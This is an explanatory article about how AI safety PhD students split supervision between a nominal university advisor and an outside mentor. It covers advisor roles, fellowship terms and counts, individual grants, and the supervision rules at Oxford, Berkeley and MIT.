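# AI safety PhD students with a nominal university advisor and an outside mentor

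## What a doctoral advisor does, and how the job came to be divided

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. From the late 2010s, some PhD students in the field worked under an unusual arrangement. A fellowship or grant from outside the university funded them. Their university advisor, the faculty member formally responsible for them (in Britain, the supervisor), did research on something else. Researchers at nonprofits, institutes and AI labs gave them much of their research guidance. Other students with outside funding had advisors who also worked on AI safety. Most of what is known about the arrangement comes from the terms of funding programmes, grant reports, a handful of first-person accounts, and studies of similar PhDs in other fields.

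### The advisor's jobs

A PhD is an apprenticeship in research that ends in a thesis. In the United States it typically takes about six years, and students often start straight after a bachelor's degree; in Britain it is shorter. In *The Ph.D. Grind*, a memoir of a computer science PhD at Stanford, Guo (2012) writes that the department wanted two to four related papers with the student as lead author, combined into a dissertation that a thesis committee of three professors would approve. New students have spent years taking set courses, and by the end of the PhD they have to be able to find a problem and solve it by themselves. No class teaches this, and according to Stanford's *PhD Advising Guide*, teaching it is the advisor's task.

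In practice the task breaks up into eight jobs:

- Admitting the student. A graduate school admits people in name, but professors in the department read the applications and often choose the ones they expect to supervise, as a professor explains in Parenthetically Speaking's *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA*.
- Paying the student. Stanford's computer science faculty have to secure support for their students as long as the students make reasonable progress. Parenthetically Speaking puts the cost at roughly $300,000 over five years and warns applicants that a potential advisor will have that sum in mind.
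- Choosing the problem, or approving the student's choice. Some advisors leave the decision entirely to the student. Others make most of the important decisions and treat the student as an assistant in the literal sense.
- Giving technical feedback, commonly at a weekly meeting. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, explain why this matters so much. Testing an idea can take six months, while an experienced researcher can often tell at once whether it is a dead end, so a student who brings an idea every week learns from far more cases than one who has to run each experiment to the finish.
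- Watching progress. The advisor tells the student where the work is weak and tells the department whether it is moving.
- Helping with papers, from the first idea to the final draft. The top conferences in Guo's field accepted between 8 and 16 percent of submissions, so a newcomer gained a lot from someone who knew what reviewers wanted.
- Writing references. A letter means more to a professor who knows the writer's standards, and the person who supervised a project is the one readers expect to hear from.
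- Signing off the thesis. At the University of Chicago the advisor chairs the student's examining committee at every stage up to the thesis defence. At Stanford, by Guo's account, the advisor had the final say.

People outside the university can easily do some of these jobs, such as paying a stipend or reading a draft. Admission and sign-off must happen at the university, so a student with full outside funding and an excellent mentor still needs an advisor.

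### How the money ties the student to a topic

Most computer science PhD students in the United States are supported mainly by the kind of post that professors' grants pay for. Of the 2,217 people who finished doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024 and reported their main source of support, 57.7 percent named research assistantships, traineeships or similar posts, and 14.9 percent named fellowships, scholarships or dissertation grants, according to the US government table *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*, from NCSES. Students on temporary visas named these assistantships and similar posts more often (63.8 percent) than citizens and permanent residents did (48.8 percent).

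An assistantship of this sort is paid from a professor's grant, and the student is hired to do the work on a particular topic that the professor has promised the funder. Chen, who won the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship, notes that a research assistant must contribute to the project in the grant application, which the assistant probably did not write. According to AAU, the association of leading American research universities, a fellowship instead goes to the student, who can take it to any university. In mathematics, 63.1 percent of new PhDs had supported themselves mainly through teaching assistantships, which do not restrict the research topic but take up time.

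Funders concerned with AI risk offered money that dealt with both constraints. A safety fellowship pays a student's stipend, and often tuition, independently of the advisor's grants. A top-up grant is smaller and supplements a stipend or replaces teaching income so that the student has time for research.

Guo had been funded by both grants and fellowships, long before these arrangements and in an unrelated field. As a master's student at MIT, he proposed his own projects, but his advisor persuaded him to do work that suited the advisor's interests and the conditions of a government grant. That work led to two papers and a departmental thesis prize. At Stanford, fellowships covered five of his six years. He still began on his advisor's project, a bug-finding program called Klee, because the advisor wanted new students for it and Guo knew he would need some advisor's support to graduate. After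 four months and nearly 1,000 hours of work, the group submitted a paper that reviewers rejected as too sloppy. Guo realised only then that he could leave, unlike the advisor's other students, who were paid from Klee grants.

Guo kept the advisor, dropped the project, and talked to nobody about research for ten weeks. He read papers without knowing what to look for, cycled around the neighbourhoods near campus and watched a lot of television. The advisor did not object, since none of the advisor's grants was paying for Guo's work. Guo later judged that going off alone so early had been a terrible mistake. His isolation was partly due to burnout and his habit of avoiding the department. When he finally emailed the advisor a thought about measuring software quality, the advisor replied quickly and with interest. The advisor had been willing to help, but no grant deadline obliged them to meet.

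Parenthetically Speaking describes the same danger from the professor's side. A fellowship makes a student attractive to more advisors and spares the advisor some fundraising. Guo found this too when a second Stanford professor took him on as a collaborator, partly because Guo cost him nothing. But an advisor may think less often about a student they don't have to fund. The student can drift for years, and when the fellowship runs out, the advisor may have no idea what the student has done and no money ready for the rest of the degree.

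An applicant can even have funding without a university or an advisor. In *Funding is All You Need*, an applicant whom all seven universities had rejected describes winning the National Science Foundation fellowship that April. The fellowship covered funding but none of an advisor's seven other jobs.

### Why students looked outside

Students who wanted to work on AI safety in the late 2010s had few professors to choose from, and much of the expertise was at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The evidence for this is mostly recollection. On a November 2021 panel held by AI Safety Support, an organisation for people entering the field, the Berkeley PhD student Rachel Freedman recalled that a few years earlier every lab she wanted to join had been at a top American programme, though interest had spread quickly since. Another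 panellist, Pablo Moreno, worked at a university where no one really knew about the subject. In *How to choose a PhD with AI Safety in mind*, a forum thread from May 2020, a student about to start a doctorate on simulating crowds asks how to move towards safety, and a MIRI researcher who had not done a PhD offers a call and some ideas for experiments. Such help was also scarce. Andrew Critch, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), wrote in *From Math Grad School to AI Alignment* that too few people worked in the field for him or most of his colleagues to mentor every qualified person who contacted them. The supply of professors has since grown. By February 2025, *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, a public list from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had nearly sixty rows.

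People in the field also encouraged students to consider advisors who worked on other things. Stephen Casper, on the 2021 panel, thought students put too much weight on whether a supervisor worked explicitly on AI safety and too little on whether the supervisor was good. He also thought the shortage was partly a matter of labels, since plenty of research on deep networks or AI policy differed from safety research mainly in how it was framed. Ngo (2023) wrote in *AGI safety career advice* that most of the best mentors did not yet work on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. A beginner might therefore learn most from someone outside the field, as long as that person would be excited to supervise a relevant project.

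That advice makes sense for learning to do research, but it leaves a gap. Gleave and colleagues think a PhD trains people very well to get ideas to work but hardly trains them to judge whether a result matters for safety, unless others in the programme care about that question. Stanford suggests that a student who has drifted from an advisor's interests and wants close involvement should change advisors or projects. Students in the divided arrangement instead kept both the advisor and the topic, and looked elsewhere for the missing guidance.

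### From the engaged advisor to the nominal one

The amount of guidance students lacked varied widely. Some had an engaged advisor in the field, so an outside researcher was one more collaborator. Freedman was in a similar position because she belonged to CHAI, a group devoted to AI safety, although its students largely set their own agendas.

Other students had an engaged advisor from another field. A specialist in reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) can see that an experiment lacks a proper baseline, critique a draft in detail, and suggest which conference might accept it. But such an advisor may be unable to judge whether the research question was worth asking, and the student needs an outside mentor mainly for that.

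Some advisors only sign forms. The student picks the problem alone or with somebody outside, nobody in the department reads the drafts, and the advisor hears about progress only when a form requires it. Many cases fall between this and close supervision, and they change over time. Advisors at Stanford often step back as their students mature, and a student about to finish may do well with less guidance than a first-year student needs.

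A nominal advisor is a university advisor who holds the formal role but gives little guidance on the content of the thesis. How nominal an advisor is depends on which jobs they leave undone, above all choosing the problem, giving technical feedback and helping with papers. An advisor who does none of those three but follows the student's progress and can write an informed reference is less nominal than one who only provides a signature.

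An advisor's research topic does not determine whether they are nominal. In the University of Rochester's *How to choose a PhD program advisor*, a professor named Lipomi recalls speaking to his Harvard advisor about science perhaps once a year. He offers this as a warning about top-ranked departments and does not suggest that the two worked on different subjects. Under Columbia's *Advising Policy*, a computer science student whose research advisor comes from outside the department's regular faculty also has a "departmental advisor", who need not work in the student's area but has to keep up with the research and stay in regular personal contact. An advisor who does this properly is more than nominal, even if they have nothing to say about the experiments.

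Topic still has an indirect effect, because professors tend to engage more deeply with work that interests them, but students report valuing the engagement itself. In *Determinants of PhD student satisfaction*, Dericks, Thompson and colleagues (2019) studied students at 63 universities in 20 countries and found that a supervisor's supportiveness predicted satisfaction better than any other factor, while the supervisor's academic qualities had no significant effect. Satisfaction is a limited measure, since a contented student can still write a weak thesis.

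An outside mentor is a researcher at a nonprofit, institute or AI lab who guides the student's research without holding the formal role of advisor. The National Academies' *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (2019) defines mentorship as a working alliance in which people support each other's growth over time, through help with careers and personal support. This doesn't require authority over a degree, but it does require time. Gleave and colleagues suggest that most people need at least an hour every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. By that standard, the MIRI researcher who offered a call in 2020 was not yet a mentor.

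A co-supervisor is a second supervisor whom the university formally recognises. Columbia requires co-advisors to take full responsibility, individually and jointly, for the student's research and progress. Researchers from outside the university can sometimes obtain formal standing. Chicago's computer science faculty, for example, may approve one as advisor to a particular student if a professor in the department agrees to act as the student's advocate. Most outside mentors of AI safety students had no such recognition and no vote on whether the thesis passed.

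## What the fellowships paid for and what they asked of advisors

The organisations that paid for AI safety PhDs had no vote on the thesis either, but they set the conditions of their funding, and those conditions show how much each wanted from the university advisor. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute ran safety fellowships that could fund a student for most of a PhD. The Long-Term Future Fund made individual grants, some covering a whole degree and others only topping up a stipend.

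### The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, chose its first class of AI fellows in 2018. According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), each fellow by then received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research costs, and tuition and fees each year through the fifth year of the PhD, so a first-year student could get five years of support and a fourth-year student two. The next call, which Bergal (2021) posted in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, offered the same annual amounts for up to five years, and the support could then be renewed. Students who already had funding could also apply if the fellowship's mission and community appealed to them.

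Open Philanthropy announced five classes:

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 (5 profiled) | 397 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not published | $1,840,000 |

The totals are estimates because tuition and exchange rates vary, and at least two totals changed after they were first announced. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, gives a total of $1,135,000 for the first class. For 2021, Good Ventures recorded five fellows and $1.3 million, while Open Philanthropy gives four fellows and $1 million but profiles five people. One of the five may have given up the award, but neither funder explains the difference.

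In 2020 Open Philanthropy accepted fewer than 3% of fellowship applicants. People who can win such a selective fellowship can usually also get into a strong department, so the fellows probably had more choice of advisor than most students who wanted to work on AI safety.

The fellows were also cheap for advisors to take on. The eight awards in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* averaged about $290,000, roughly the full cost an advisor would otherwise have paid. The average for the eleven 2022 fellows was only about $167,000, but Open Philanthropy split the cost of five of them equally with the Future of Life Institute, and another, Adam Gleave, was already in the fifth year of a PhD.

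In return, Open Philanthropy asked very little of the advisor. Neither the 2020 notice nor the 2021 call mentions any commitment by a professor to supervise work on AI safety, or to supervise it in a particular way. The 2021 call required letters of recommendation, but those are about the applicant. The fellowship was open to any research topic within AI, and Open Philanthropy gave fellows a "broad mandate" to work out for themselves which research was most valuable, discuss it with like-minded students and professors, and act on their conclusions. It looked for applicants with academic ability, careful reasoning, and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research.

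A fellow could use that freedom to leave an advisor's project, as Guo had done at Stanford, but had no more protection than Guo against drifting afterwards. Besides money, the funder itself offered only the chance to meet people. In its announcements for 2018 to 2021, it promised gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could get to know one another and meet other researchers with similar interests. In the 2022 announcement, it still wrote about building a community but did not mention the gatherings. A student might well find an outside mentor at such an event, but the fellowship did not assign one, and one or two gatherings a year are no substitute for regular meetings.

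### What came after 2022

No sixth class appears to have followed. The list of fellowship grants that Open Philanthropy still had online in November 2025 ends with 2022. By then it was making more of its grants to individuals through open calls, through which it found hundreds of promising individuals and small projects in 2022 alone, as Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

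The nearest replacement is Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, a general programme that pays for graduate study, internships, career breaks and independent study. It has no annual deadline or fixed award. Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, with a budget, a CV and transcripts. The old fellowship welcomed students who already had funding, whereas the newer programme may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support elsewhere. It makes a partial exception for students whose existing funding restricts their research topic or requires them to teach.

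Recipients must report other income and any change in their enrolment. The published terms don't mention any commitment from an advisor or offer a cohort of fellows. One past recipient, Cecil Abungu, used a grant from late 2021 for a PhD on law and AI at Cambridge while working for a programme that trains African researchers in AI governance. Abungu told the funder that without the grant he would probably have had to take other work to pay for the degree.

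Open Philanthropy also tried paying the university. In July 2023 it recommended $500,000 over four years to Princeton for teaching, course development and research by two of Elad Hazan's graduate students, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — Graduate Student Support*, part of a database that reproduces grant descriptions. The students worked on optimisation algorithms, which search for the best settings of a model, and the grant was to help them explore moving into AI alignment. They could do this without first finding a new advisor.

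### The Buterin fellowship and the advisor's promise

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, was much more specific about the advisor. Its PhD fellowship is named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the first class started in 2022. The funding was similar to Open Philanthropy's. FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension; an annual stipend of $40,000 in the United States, Britain and Canada; and a $10,000 fund for expenses such as travel and computing. Earlier calls described the stipend as up to $40,000. FLI adjusted the stipend to local conditions in other countries.

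Fellows had to work on the narrower topic of "AI existential safety", which FLI defines as research on how AI could permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, for instance by causing extinction, and on how to prevent that. Work on keeping self-driving cars from colliding or on improving a model that generates images qualifies only as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk.

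A restriction like that can put a student in an awkward position, because a professor of reinforcement learning may gladly host a student who costs the group nothing and then expect help with its papers on making agents more capable. FLI's autumn 2023 call addressed this in advance by making funding conditional on an advisor confirming to FLI that they would support the student's work on AI existential safety. A student with several advisors needed confirmation from all of them, so Zhijing Jin, a fellow in the 2022 class with four co-supervisors, would have needed four confirmations under that rule.

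For first-year students, one professor's confirmation was enough, because in some American departments they spend the year rotating between research groups before they settle on one. A student who later changed advisor needed a new confirmation from the new advisor, or the fellowship stopped. This requirement gave students a good argument against an advisor who wanted to change the subject, but it also made leaving harder, since they had to find a professor who would both take them on and endorse the topic.

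An advisor who confirmed support was giving permission for the research. The advisor did not have to know anything about AI safety, meet the student at any particular interval or read drafts, so a fully nominal advisor could sign in good faith. FLI asked more of the mentors who hosted its postdoctoral fellows. The mentor, normally a professor, had to commit in writing to support the research, mentor the fellow, and make sure that the fellow had an office and a place in the local research community. FLI may have assumed that a PhD student's department would provide all this anyway, but that was a risky assumption for a student whose advisor worked on something else.

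Fellows also had to send FLI a progress report of about one page by 1 July each year to show that they were still eligible. A report that short can show that a student is still enrolled and working on the right subject, but it gives a funder little detail for judging whether an experiment is sound.

The most useful help with supervision came before the PhD began. FLI reimbursed shortlisted applicants for the fees of up to five PhD applications. Chen and Jin, both fellows in the first class, report that FLI also invited them to an information session about research groups suited to existential safety research. A student who found such a group might not need an outside mentor. Once the PhD began, FLI, like Open Philanthropy, offered events where fellows could meet other people in the field.

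FLI lists only 17 PhD fellows, eight in the class of 2022 and two or three in each class since. The five it shared with Open Philanthropy were all in that first class. FLI took applications until November 2025 but announced that it would accept none in the autumn of 2026 while it reassessed the programme's direction. It has given no date for reopening. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems and people, had meanwhile started a smaller alternative for students who were already enrolled or due to start in 2024 or 2025. It paid up to $40,000 a year for living costs, plus tuition where necessary, or topped up an existing stipend to that amount.

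### Individual grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations, and a small group of managers decides which projects to support. Its grants to PhD students had no standard terms. A student described a problem, a manager decided whether money would solve it, and the fund published the reasoning. The results for Sören Mindermann and Richard Ngo, for example, were very different.

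Mindermann was about to start a machine learning PhD at Oxford on a stipend of £15,000 a year. He wanted to roughly double that for three or four years. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) grant report records a top-up grant of $36,982, which the fund expected to last about two years. He wrote in his application that he was short of money for decent accommodation, quicker health care and meals out with colleagues, and that he lost time comparing prices. He also wrote that Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which ran its own doctoral scholarships, would co-supervise him so that he could concentrate on AI strategy, the study of how societies should handle advanced AI. They would have several joint meetings a month, and Mindermann would have a desk at the institute.

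In this case, the supervision was in place and only the money was missing. Oliver Habryka, the manager who wrote up the grant, thought Oxford's budget rules made it hard for FHI to pay for such things itself. He was not very excited about the work of Dafoe's team and relied largely on his trust in other researchers at the institute.

A year later, Ngo's grant was for a whole PhD. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) grant report lists up to $150,000 for tuition and living expenses during a three-year PhD in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge. Ngo had applied after the normal deadline for university funding, so without the grant he would have had to wait a year. If other funders also supported him, he was to return part of the money. His topic was the analogy between how human intelligence developed and how artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities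 like a person's, might develop.

Asya Bergal, who later posted Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, was the manager responsible for the grant. She justified it by citing Ngo's earlier writing, his degrees, and the fact that his job at DeepMind would have kept him mainly on engineering. She does not name a university advisor or discuss who would guide the research. That may have seemed unnecessary for someone who had already written what she considered the best account of why such AI might be an existential threat.

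Ngo spent one year on the PhD. He left it in 2021 to work on AI governance at OpenAI, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with him. He later resigned from OpenAI, as Transformer reported in *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. He left the PhD for a job in the field that the grant was meant to help, so the unfinished degree should not be blamed on poor supervision. The fund had paid for Ngo to move from engineering to conceptual questions about AI, and he continued to work on them at OpenAI, though anyone who wanted a finished thesis from the grant would have been disappointed.

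Mindermann finished his PhD. His research group's profile, OATML's *Sören Mindermann*, gives the dates 2019 to 2023 and lists Yarin Gal and Dafoe as supervisors and Oxford and DeepMind as co-funders. His student record, the University of Oxford Department of Computer Science's *Soren Mindermann*, lists only Gal, so it is unclear whether Dafoe was formally a co-supervisor or, in practice, an outside mentor in another part of the same university. Mindermann later became scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report, according to SCAI's *Sören Mindermann* (2025).

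ML Anthology's *Mindermann, Sören* lists mostly machine learning papers, including one on choosing training data and another on detecting when language models lie. It also lists a paper on the alignment problem that he wrote with Ngo and Lawrence Chan. It covers machine learning venues, so it might miss work on strategy.

Two other grants come closer to splitting supervision between a university advisor and an outside mentor. In the same 2019 round, the fund gave $20,000 to Alexander Siegenfeld, a fifth-year physics student at MIT, for independent research on complex systems that he hoped would clarify problems in AI safety. His advisor, Yaneer Bar-Yam, specialized in complex systems, and researchers at MIRI were to evaluate the resulting paper and help him decide what to do next. A MIRI researcher had also recommended him. The manager who approved the grant disclosed that he and Siegenfeld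 had been friends since college.

The other student, Marius Hobbhahn, got a nine-month stipend to do AI safety research alongside his PhD in Tübingen. ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, written by the team that made the grant, reports that he wrote several papers with leading researchers and later founded Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. This arrangement requires the least of the advisor because the safety research doesn't have to go into the thesis, but the student has to find time for both.

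### How many fellows had an advisor outside AI safety

None of these funders published figures on how closely advisors supervised their students. But Open Philanthropy's announcements profile 41 fellows, and 32 of the profiles name at least one current PhD advisor, so readers can check how often those advisors worked in another field.

The table below counts an advisor as working on AI safety if they had publicly taken up the subject, under that name or as alignment, by the year of the award. A fellow with several advisors needed only one who met this test. Four advisors did. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan belonged to Berkeley's CHAI. Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, had co-written an influential list of safety problems in 2016. David Krueger was building an alignment group at Cambridge. The Long-Term Future Fund gave the group $200,000 in start-up money for computing, according to ARM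 Fund's *Grants*.

| Class | At least one advisor in AI safety | Named advisors all in other fields | No advisor named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 2019 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2020 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 7 | 25 | 9 |

By this strict rule, only 7 of the 32 fellows had an advisor in the field. None of the 2018 fellows did. Three of the eight 2022 fellows did, namely Cassidy Laidlaw, advised by Russell and Dragan, and Lauro Langosco and Usman Anwar, both advised by Krueger. The numbers are tiny, but the increase fits students' recollections of a shortage of professors in the late 2010s.

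The result depends heavily on how broadly AI safety is defined. Andreas Krause at ETH Zurich worked on machine learning for robots that must not damage themselves or anything else while they learn. Percy Liang at Stanford studied how to guarantee that a model withstands deliberate attempts to fool it, and could reasonably be counted either way. A broader definition that includes professors of robustness, safe learning, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and formal verification would add at least eight fellows, bringing the total to nearly half. Casper's remark on the 2021 panel that part of the shortage was a matter of labels applies here.

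A bigger problem is that an advisor counted as being in another field may have worked in the same field as the student. Noam Brown, a 2018 fellow, used game theory to build the first AI that beat top players at no-limit poker, and his advisor, Tuomas Sandholm, was an expert in that area. Cody Coleman worked on making machine learning cheaper with two professors of computer systems. Because Open Philanthropy accepted any topic within AI, many of its fellows were writing ordinary machine learning theses with advisors well placed to guide them. The 25 fellows in the middle column are therefore closer to an upper limit on how many had a topic outside their advisor's field than to an estimate.

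Little can be inferred from the nine blanks. Five belong to students who had not yet started and may not have had an advisor. Gleave's profile also has a blank, although he was in his fifth year.

Professors also moved into AI safety, so a student who started with an advisor outside the field could have one inside it before finishing the thesis. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford theorist of deep learning, advised one fellow in the 2020 class and another in 2022. By April 2022 he had also received interpretability funding from a $16.6 million round of alignment grants, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. So had Ruth Fong, a 2018 fellow who was by then at Princeton. Chris Maddison, another 2018 fellow, was co-supervising a member of the 2020 class within two years.

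The count doesn't show how common nominal advising was, because the profiles don't record how often fellows met their advisors, who read the drafts or who chose the problem. Some mention guidance from outside the university. Aidan Gomez's lists a researcher at Google Brain, and Ethan Perez's lists work with Facebook AI Research. Both were large industrial labs doing mainstream machine learning. In these announcements, a fellow who got most of their advice from a safety researcher at a nonprofit would look much like one who saw their advisor every week.

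## What a university advisor does for a thesis outside their own field

Even a fellow who got nearly all their advice from a nonprofit needed a professor to sign off on their thesis. The rules at Oxford, Berkeley and MIT set out what that professor must do and how much of the work an outside mentor can share.

### Who may supervise and what they sign

In the University of Oxford's science division, which includes computer science, a student can have several supervisors, but one must be the "responsible supervisor". That person looks after the student's academic progress and welfare and signs the forms that move the student from one stage of the degree to the next. The role normally goes to a senior member of staff on a permanent contract, or to a researcher whose fellowship will last as long as the student's degree.

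Oxford can also appoint a co-supervisor from outside the university, such as an employee of a company or a national laboratory. The co-supervisor normally needs a relevant doctorate, expertise in the subject of the thesis and at least three years' experience in research and development. An Oxford academic has to supervise alongside them. A senior researcher at DeepMind could meet these conditions, but the MIRI researcher who offered help in the 2020 forum thread would not normally qualify, because they had not done a PhD.

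The professor's duties also depend on whether the outside mentor is formally appointed to the supervisory team. Oxford students can typically expect to meet their supervisor or another member of the team every two weeks, averaged over the year. If the mentor is on the team, their meetings count, so the professor can meet the student less often without breaking the code. If the mentor is only informal, the professor should still see the student that often, even with little to say about the topic.

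Oxford requires the responsible supervisor to be doing research in the relevant discipline, and the division tells departments not to admit a candidate if neither the university nor its colleges can offer suitable specialist supervision. The expertise rule is awkward for AI safety students because its effect depends on what counts as the discipline. If it is machine learning, any professor doing research in machine learning can supervise a thesis on AI safety. A department that treated AI safety as a separate discipline would have far fewer supervisors to choose from.

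The University of Oxford's *General Regulations Governing Research Degrees* let a board place a new research student under any member of the university "or other competent person". Oxford's humanities departments, where a philosophy thesis on AI might belong, have their own *Code of Practice on Supervision of Graduate Research Students* (2023), which lets a supervisor who takes a job elsewhere stay on as co-supervisor with the faculty board's approval. A similar rule would help any student whose professor left for an AI lab halfway through the thesis.

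A student in electrical engineering and computer sciences (EECS) at Berkeley who cannot find a permanent faculty advisor has to leave the programme, according to the department's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024). The department gives new students a temporary advisor to sign their forms and expects them to name a permanent one by the end of the second semester. The permanent advisor evaluates the research, decides when the thesis is ready for approval and chairs the committee that examines it.

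Berkeley allows an off-campus person "of sufficient distinction" to be a research advisor by special request, as long as a member of the university's Academic Senate, broadly a regular professor, is co-advisor. The handbook's examples are a professor at Stanford and researchers at two nearby institutes. A student can also ask for an outsider on the thesis committee through the *EECS Non-Senate Committee Request Form*, which requires the outsider's CV, the faculty advisor's approval, and three or four sentences on why nobody on campus could offer the same expertise. That case may be harder to make for AI safety at Berkeley than almost anywhere else, since Russell, Dragan and Steinhardt have all been professors there.

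The general rules in MIT's *Thesis* make supervision by a professor or a department-approved staff member a "fixed requirement". A graduate committee has to approve the subject before the research begins, and MIT gives no thesis credit for work that a student started without the department's prior approval. If a student begins a safety project with an outside mentor one summer and later wants to turn it into a chapter, the work could be ineligible for credit.

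The supervisor of an MIT computer science thesis has to sign the EECS department's *Doctoral Thesis Supervisor Agreement* (2021), confirming that the student's proposal "is adequate for a Doctoral Thesis" and that they are willing to help guide the research and evaluate the thesis as a reader. They also have to approve the final text before the student uploads it, according to the department's *Materials and Forms for Graduate Students*. The department allows internships only in the summer and in January, which limits how long a student can work beside a mentor at a lab or nonprofit.

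A professor of computer vision could honestly sign the MIT statement about a safety thesis. The signer has to judge whether the proposal would make a thesis, which a specialist in a neighbouring field can usually do, and not whether the work would make AI safer. A purely nominal role is harder to reconcile with the promise to help guide the research, or with Oxford's fortnightly meetings, unless an official co-supervisor holds them. A professor who only signs forms does not meet these universities' own standards for an advisor.

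### Fitting safety research around the degree

Some students wrote their thesis on AI safety with the permission of an advisor from another field. Others wrote their thesis on their advisor's subject and did safety research alongside it.

A student who wanted to write a thesis on safety first had to persuade a professor. Two of the four PhD students on AI Safety Support's 2021 panel gave advice on how to do this. Rachel Freedman suggested presenting the idea as an extension of the professor's recent work. Stephen Casper thought students could describe most safety topics as solutions to near-term problems, and that they should be as good at talking about self-driving cars or biased models as about artificial general intelligence.

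A Buterin fellow, by contrast, had to show FLI a link to existential risk. The same thesis might need one description for the advisor and another for the funder. Both can be true, since a method for making a model behave reliably may be useful now and later. But a professor who has agreed to the near-term version may not realise that the student also has longer-term aims, and may object when the research moves towards them.

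Pablo Moreno's university had nobody who really knew about AI safety, so he looked for a supervisor who was open to new topics and would give him enough freedom to go to AI safety camps and conferences, where he could meet people who did know the field. He recommended asking a professor's current students how happy they were and how much freedom they had. A professor like this contributes to the safety side of a thesis mainly by letting the student pursue it, which takes little effort and helps the student a great deal.

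If no supervisor would allow a safety thesis, Moreno suggested picking one who could teach skills that safety research would need later, such as reinforcement learning or work with large language models. Lewis Hammond, the fourth panellist, knew several people already doing AI PhDs on that basis. Casper pointed out that these students didn't have to wait to contribute to safety research, since they could write a survey paper or post an idea on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion took place. He thought a good post there could change how people saw a research direction, and that a blog post might be worth listing on a CV. In most sciences, work outside the thesis and the journals would help a student's career much less.

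In July 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Marius Hobbhahn $30,103, or about $3,300 a month for nine months, to do safety research alongside his PhD. ARM Fund attributes the award to his record of publishing safety research on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on alignment, and his place in a highly selective German scholarship programme. Neither reason involves his advisor, and he had already shown that he could do safety research without one.

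The grant seems to have worked. Hobbhahn wrote papers, and his nonprofit, Apollo Research, soon became a partner of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce. But ARM Fund is presenting its own team's past success, and a student with Hobbhahn's record might have done well anyway. His case shows that parallel research can work for a student who is already productive. A beginner with no publications and no mentor would take a much bigger risk with the same nine months.

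Parallel work also leaves less time for safety. One commenter on the essay by Gleave and colleagues pointed out that PhD students spend most of their time on research, so a thesis in an unrelated field uses up years that could have gone into safety. Hammond, about halfway through a British PhD, found it far too short and hard to extend. American students have longer but may need permission for outside work. MIT's computer science department, for example, requires approval for outside employment.

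A student can also start with the advisor's topic and change later. Gleave and colleagues recommend spending the first year or two learning to do research, working on other people's ideas and on non-safety projects if necessary, while keeping a list of safety ideas. The student then moves on to the ideas that both they and the advisor think are strong. An advisor from another field can therefore teach the student a lot early on, and will have seen them finish a project by the time they propose one on safety.

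### A good advisor or a safety topic

When the panellists discussed what to look for, they mostly put the advisor ahead of the topic. Moreno thought finding a good supervisor mattered most, because it made a huge difference to whether a student had enough support and avoided burning out. Freedman advised looking for a group with good collaborators, a good advisor and room for relevant topics, wherever it was. Hammond was the most emphatic, though he was talking about undergraduates, whose main aim is to get into a good master's or PhD programme. All four panellists were still doing their PhDs, so none could yet judge the advice by how their own theses had turned out.

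Hammond also wished he had found out more about the other people in his group before joining. He warned that postdoctoral researchers may do most of the supervising if a professor is very busy or well known. Casper agreed that students paid too little attention to who else was in the lab. An advisor who knows nothing about AI safety may still have a student or postdoc who knows the subject.

Another commenter on the essay by Gleave and colleagues objected that many PhDs teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud. The commenter argued that anyone who could not find an advisor who did clear and honest research would learn more in almost any other job. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such advisors and should question a professor's current students before accepting an offer. But he thought a PhD under a mediocre advisor still had some value, because students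 also learn from classes, labmates, postdocs and peer reviewers. They pick up habits such as comparing a method with a proper baseline, repeating an experiment with different random starting points, and reporting the uncertainty in their results. He often found these habits missing from safety research by people who had neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced researcher.

Most of the people Gleave had seen go through a PhD with a flawed advisor became fine researchers, though he acknowledged that this might only show that universities admit capable people. This is still a fairly good argument for doing a safety thesis in an ordinary machine learning department, which can teach the student to run a sound experiment even if the advisor is rarely around. It's a weaker argument for doing a conceptual or philosophical thesis there, because the labmates and reviewers would have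 little to offer on those subjects too.

### How much an advisor's promise was worth

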